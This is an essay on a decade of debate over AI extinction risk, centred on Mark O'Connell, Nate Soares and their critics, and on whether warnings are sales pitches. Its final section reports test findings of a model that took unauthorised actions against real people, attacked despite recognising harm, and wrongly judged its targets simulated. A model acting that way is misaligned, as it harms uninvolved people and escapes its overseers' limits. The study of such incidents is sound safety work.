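AI became a regular theme of his Irish Times column. A January 2025 column ran under a headline that called AI "a machine of exploitation", and the summary of a March column said that hype was hiding the possibility that AI "might not be so smart after all". The March summary is one of the few places where O'Connell doubts the technology more than the people behind it, and it has aged badly. Progress had already picked up in late 2024, when companies released "reasoning" models that could answer harder questions, as *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) recounts.

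O'Connell's Irish Times column of 26 April 2025, *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI*, is about people who want machines to take over. It begins with a story from the technologist Jaron Lanier about some young AI scientists he met at a lunch in Palo Alto. They said they would never have a "bio baby", because parents become committed to their human child when they ought to be committed to the AI of the future. O'Connell connects this attitude with effective accelerationism, a movement to reach superintelligence as fast as possible and without regulation. He sees the ideas of the English philosopher Nick Land behind the movement. Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near future".

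O'Connell then turns to Musk, who had just posted, "It increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence." A bootloader is the small piece of code that starts a computer's operating system. O'Connell takes the post to mean that people matter only because they are needed to start the machines, and he thinks it shows Musk's contempt for humanity.

Musk had used the same image in August 2014, and O'Connell quoted it in *To Be a Machine*: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." Musk added then that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. In 2025 he expressed neither hope nor regret. The earlier post, which O'Connell doesn't mention in the column, makes his reading less certain. Musk may have come to approve of the outcome, or he may have been repeating an old fear in a flatter tone. He didn't say in either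 post that the outcome would be good. Still, he had founded his own AI company in 2023, and if he is building machines that he expects to replace humanity, O'Connell has some grounds for the charge.

O'Connell distinguishes between accelerationists who expect abundance and those who expect machines to overthrow humanity, but he doesn't separate either group from people who fear that outcome. He writes that many of the people he met while reporting in 2014 and 2015 held some version of the ideas in Lanier's story. Some did, but Soares had left Google to prevent what the accelerationists want. The column doesn't mention that such people existed.

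On what matters, though, O'Connell is closer to Soares in the column than he was before. In 2017 he was worrying about his son's job, but by 2025 he was appalled by people who thought it unethical to have a son at all. Both men think it would be terrible if machines replaced humanity, though they disagree about how likely it is. On likelihood, O'Connell concedes that in 2014 and 2015 there was "no real sense" that AI would so quickly come to define and deform the world. AI was "an article of faith" among the people he interviewed, and they were closer to right about its importance than the public was.

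### What Soares has argued since

Soares's main claim is no longer that the world neglects AI safety. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky argue that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would very probably cause human extinction, and that governments will have to act together to stop developers from racing to build it. Soares has also said that he is much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research.

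Soares's new position weakens O'Connell's best objection to his old one. O'Connell had mocked a story in which good code would save everybody, which made programmers the only possible heroes. Soares, a former programmer, now thinks nobody knows how to write that code, and he wants politicians to stop programmers from trying. He may still enjoy being the one who warns people, but if his remedy worked, most of the credit would go to diplomats and inspectors.

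Soares has also found a use for ridicule. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a talk he gave at Harvard that March. He opened by asking the audience to imagine mad scientists breeding incredibly intelligent "razor crabs", which they plan to put in control of Facebook accounts, robots, factories and weapons. People might laugh at first, he said, but they should start to worry once the scientists show some progress. The analogy assumes that clever machines will be as dangerous as crabs with razors, which is the point in dispute. But it works rather well as an answer to O'Connell's kind of comedy, because a listener in 2015 could reasonably laugh at the idea given the technology of the time, which has since changed.

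### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. Lichtenberg thought this warning differed in how far it spread and in the political climate at the time.

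O'Connell's column about ten years of such predictions appeared on 19 September. According to the summary printed with it, apocalyptic ideas feed "a viciously recursive AI hype cycle" and serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". This is a form of the sales-pitch argument, the claim that AI companies' warnings of extinction advertise the power of their products and attract investors. It would also explain why the "philosopher kings" of capitalism were so publicly afraid of the thing they prized most, which had puzzled O'Connell in *To Be a Machine*. But he could believe all of this and still think, on some days, that Soares was right.

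## How other critics use the religious comparison and where they disagree

O'Connell's September column takes a position close to that of writers who think the AI industry profits from frightening people. In his earlier book, he had agreed with critics who see an old faith behind Silicon Valley's hopes. Some of these critics think the fear's resemblance to religion discredits it, while others use the resemblance only to explain why people find such ideas attractive. They also disagree about whether the people who give the warnings are sincere.

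### An account from inside a lost faith

The American essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up in a sect whose pastors repeatedly announced new dates for the Rapture. At Bible school she learned that history passes through a series of stages and that the present one is the second to last. By 2006 she had dropped out, stopped believing in God and started waitressing in Chicago, where a bartender lent her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a 2017 essay, which the Oxford Martin School reproduces in abridged form, she recalls that the book seemed like "a secret gospel". Like her Bible school, Kurzweil divided history into epochs and placed the present shortly before a great change.

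O'Gieblyn argues that transhumanism is a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology, passed on through the Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin and his close friend Julian Huxley, a secular humanist. Teilhard expected a global network of machines to merge human minds and bring about the biblical resurrection. Huxley liked the vision but thought it didn't need the religion, and in a 1951 lecture he called the result "Transhumanism". This is better evidence of descent than the similarities between texts that John Gray and Geraci mostly relied on, because Huxley knew whose ideas he was adapting.

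She also explains that transhumanism appealed to her because it promised to restore, through science, the hope of eternal life that science had taken away, without asking her to accept a God who permits suffering. In a later book, which The Marginalian (2023) quotes, she calls her interest in Kurzweil "a kind of transference" that let her keep worrying about the theological problems she had struggled with at Bible school.

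At her most obsessed, O'Gieblyn concluded that Kurzweil's predictions might be the very events the Bible describes, and she searched her old study Bible for signs of them. She then took the resemblance as confirmation, though a sceptic would find it embarrassing. She doesn't argue that Kurzweil must be wrong because his story is Christian.

O'Connell never had a faith of this kind to lose. He was revolted by the idea of life as a pattern in a computer, which had seduced her, and was tempted only by the fear. Her essay is about the hope of resurrection, so it can't explain that fear.

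### Cegłowski's objections, ten years on

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski thinks the resemblance to religion counts against the argument for AI existential risk, but he also attacks the argument directly. He did both in a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). People still share the talk, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it in June.

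Cegłowski set out six premises behind Bostrom's case: thinking minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter; minds much cleverer than ours are possible; computers can still get far smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to redesign itself repeatedly to become cleverer. He objected mostly to the last two and to some assumptions that he thought Bostrom had slipped in beside them.

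| What the argument assumes | Cegłowski's objection in 2016 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can grow far beyond the human level | Nobody can define it, and it may involve trade-offs | Partly open |
| Greater intelligence brings power over others | Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier | Weaker, since models now act through computers and networks |
| A very clever machine could keep one simple goal | Complex minds probably have complex motives | Open |
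| A machine would develop at electronic speed | It would need a long childhood among people | Much weaker, since companies train models in months |
| A machine would want to improve itself | His brilliant roommate only wanted to play video games | Weaker, since developers can simply assign the work |
| It could improve itself repeatedly | A neural network has no part to tweak, and progress depends on data | Weaker, though training still takes vast amounts of data and computing |

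His objection to the idea of AI self-improvement has held up worst. He pictured a mind operating on its own brain, and he was right that neural networks offer no obvious place to cut. But AI systems have begun to help in a more ordinary way, by doing the work of the people who build the next system. This requires no ambition from the AI, because the company that owns it already wants a better system. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes large gains in a single year in autonomy, hacking ability and how much AI can speed up AI research.

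One of his objections is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would turn out well, but it also strengthens the case for fearing it. "We can't build anything right," he said, not even a secure webcam, so nobody should expect programmers to give a superintelligence a safe and stable set of values. Soares now makes much the same argument.

Cegłowski then offered a way to reject the argument without answering it. He imagined people in funny robes coming to your door with irrefutable proof that a UFO is on its way, and said you should still conclude that they belong to a cult. He called this the outside view. Viewed this way, AI risk looked to him like "Religion 2.0", in which programmers who don't believe in God imagine building one, which will be benevolent or a devil depending on the quality of the code. In his account, believers say that the fate of the world is at stake and everyone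 must act now, "and of course, they need money!"

Taking the outside view, or judging an idea by the people who hold it, is sensible for anyone who hears from many cranks and has little time. But the result depends on who those people are, and the group has changed since 2016. It now includes Geoffrey Hinton, who could be wrong but is not an obvious crank. He won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, and he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10% to 20%.

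Cegłowski calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person". Driving home at night in Vermont, he used to listen to a radio show about fringe theories, and he sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned to distrust the feeling of being convinced. O'Connell was just as unsure of his own judgement, but Soares's argument made him distrust his disbelief instead. Cegłowski did more than O'Connell to help a reader decide, because he said which steps in the argument he rejected, so later events could count against him.

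### Gebru and Torres on the politics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres care less about whether the ideas resemble a religion than about whom they benefit. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, and singularitarians especially emphasise the Singularity. Cosmists want to remake the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermists try to protect the very distant future.

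In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between Torres and Gebru, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and traces it to early twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Some of them asked why they should stop at the best possible humans. Gebru had expected to find a subtle influence on the effort to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas, but concluded that "the link is direct". Torres, a former longtermist, was dismayed by how often racist and ableist attitudes turned up once they started looking.

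Gebru and Torres make their strongest case about the present, arguing that companies use the language of "safety" to avoid answering for systems that already harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They want researchers to build tools for defined tasks, for which engineers can write safety procedures. These arguments don't depend on the intellectual origins of the movements they criticise, which are ambiguous. Huxley, whom O'Gieblyn presents as the heir of a Jesuit, was also a eugenicist, so writers can use him to make transhumanism look either Christian or racist. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether a label for such a loose group of beliefs is informative. The label does help to describe a social world, since Bostrom alone has ties to most of the seven movements, but it is a poor guide to whether he is right about AI.

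Torres says that those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up share a vision of utopia, and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone. This fairly describes Soares, who hopes to outlive his body. But the disagreement about likelihood determines what each side wants done. Soares wants governments to prevent the kind of AI that Gebru and Torres also don't want anyone to build.

O'Connell shares these critics' suspicion of rich men with plans for the human species, but he attributes those plans to capitalism and the fear of death. He writes about most transhumanists with more pity than anger.

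### Whether the people giving the warnings mean them

Richard Seymour, a writer on the left, argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of AI doom help sell AI. He borrows the term "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". In his argument, a company that says its product might end the human race is also telling investors that nothing else is as important. The company can even use the danger to justify building the product, on the grounds that worse people will build it if conscientious people don't. Yet Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say in good faith".

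He also objects on technical grounds that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers speak of its "goals" because this helps them predict what it will do in the conditions they have tested, but then treat those goals as real causes that could give rise to new ones, such as self-preservation. He is right that a description that works in tested conditions may fail elsewhere. But a thermostat can turn on the heating without an inner life, and Russell's argument does not depend on machines having goals of their own.

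In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities because they work on the technology. In his view, the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, so successfully that the men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He would rather challenge the framing than argue about probabilities. That is a good rule for journalists, but it can't settle whether the warnings are true, since they could still be right even if the framing flatters the people who make them.

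Other critics are less charitable. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that the remedies proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, are too modest for someone who thinks civilisation may be a year or two from disaster. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan calls the warnings of executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk "politics masked as predictions".

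O'Connell's published position is closer to Seymour's than to O'Sullivan's, because the people he portrayed in 2017 clearly believed their own warnings. Soares, for example, was then working for a small institute that had nothing to sell.

### Testing the sales-pitch argument

The figures do look bad for Anthropic. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the catastrophic dangers of AI. The New Republic points out that seventeen days later the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In September Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%, and in November the company went public. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, nearly four times the earlier figure. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic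 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

So the warnings did not scare investors away, but it is much harder to show that they attracted the money. Investors normally negotiate a $30 billion round over weeks or months, so they had probably begun before Amodei's essay appeared. A company that often warns and often raises money will also sometimes do one soon after the other without planning to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the final valuation fell short of an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. Many things move a share price, so the shortfall doesn't prove that Hubinger's remark cost the company anything, but it should make critics wary of inferring a motive from timing.

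The history is a bigger problem for the argument. O'Sullivan traces the idea of runaway machine intelligence to John von Neumann in the 1950s and the mathematician Irving John Good in the 1960s, when no company had such a machine to sell. Wiener's warning dates from 1960. Ball mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Hawking's prophecies, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the industry imposed the story. Seymour partly answers this by pointing out that fear of AI was among the reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015. That shows how companies came to use a fear they did not invent, and it may explain why the public hears so much about it.

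Many of the people who give warnings stand to gain little from them. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Coxon resigned about two months before Anthropic went public, an odd time to leave if he wanted money, although departing employees can often keep shares they have already earned. Nobody could have counted on the publicity either. His post had more than 100 million views within days, while a very similar one by the former OpenAI researcher Jan Leike in 2024 had 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg. A writer for the newsletter Interconnects agrees that "fear sells" but thinks Coxon had no idea how big the reaction would be. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. An established company would gain nothing from a ban on the product it is racing to build, though it may welcome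 rules that burden smaller rivals.

People who still work for the companies have also asked for slower progress. Lichtenberg reports that an open letter in July 2026 urged the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. The letter is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because slower development would delay the products the signers' employers sell. The evidence is still modest, because signing is easy and a slowdown that applied to every company would not put any of them behind its rivals.

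A warning about a powerful technology can be sincere, profitable and true at once, because the same property makes the technology valuable and dangerous. Dynamite is useful to a quarry owner because it can bring down a hillside, which is also why he should store it carefully. A salesman who describes its force accurately will attract customers and alarm the neighbours, whatever he feels about it. Investors may even prefer a founder who sincerely believes in the product's power, so sincere warnings can be profitable even if nobody planned them.

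The profit motive gives outsiders good reason to discount what AI companies say about themselves, especially their claim that they must build advanced AI first because they are the responsible ones. It gives much less reason to discount the danger, which the companies' greed would make worse if it is real. Some of the industry's opponents on the left have drawn this distinction. Eight days before Seymour's article appeared, Garrison Lovely wrote in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that AI poses existential risks, in which he includes upheaval in the job market, and that managing them will require challenging the industry's power. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, David Futrelle (2026) urged readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

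### Evidence from the machines themselves

In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment "given our current technology". He was right to add that qualification, because researchers can now run experiments on some parts of the argument. In October the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that a model in one of its tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test.

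The follow-up work is more informative than the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the Anthropic model back into simulated versions of the test. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. This bears on the usual reply to Russell, that a clever machine would know what people mean, because a model can apparently identify what would do harm and still do it.

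The findings don't show that AI could cause human extinction. The institute says no real-world harm resulted, and it then tightened its controls, so people could still intervene. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that the company puts on its general-release models. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 runs. The findings also don't show a machine with a secret ambition, since the model was working on its assigned task and went beyond the limits.

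The model also often reasoned that its targets were simulated, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. The researchers sensibly advise evaluators not to excuse bad conduct for this reason. A system that wrongly convinces itself that nobody is real would also be dangerous outside a test, even if, as a sceptic could say, it thought it was playing a game.

O'Gieblyn's pastors could only wait for the Rapture and then announce another date, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues could rerun the scenario, change the conditions and try other models. If the models had behaved well, that would have been evidence against one part of the fear. The evidence is far from establishing the final step, in which a machine far more capable than people permanently escapes their control.

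Cegłowski opened his talk with the fear, raised in 1945 before the first atomic bomb test, that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. It sounded as apocalyptic as anything Soares has said, but physicists at Los Alamos calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands minds or neural networks well enough to do the same for superintelligence. Researchers can find faults in existing models, but they can't calculate the margin of safety for one that nobody has built.
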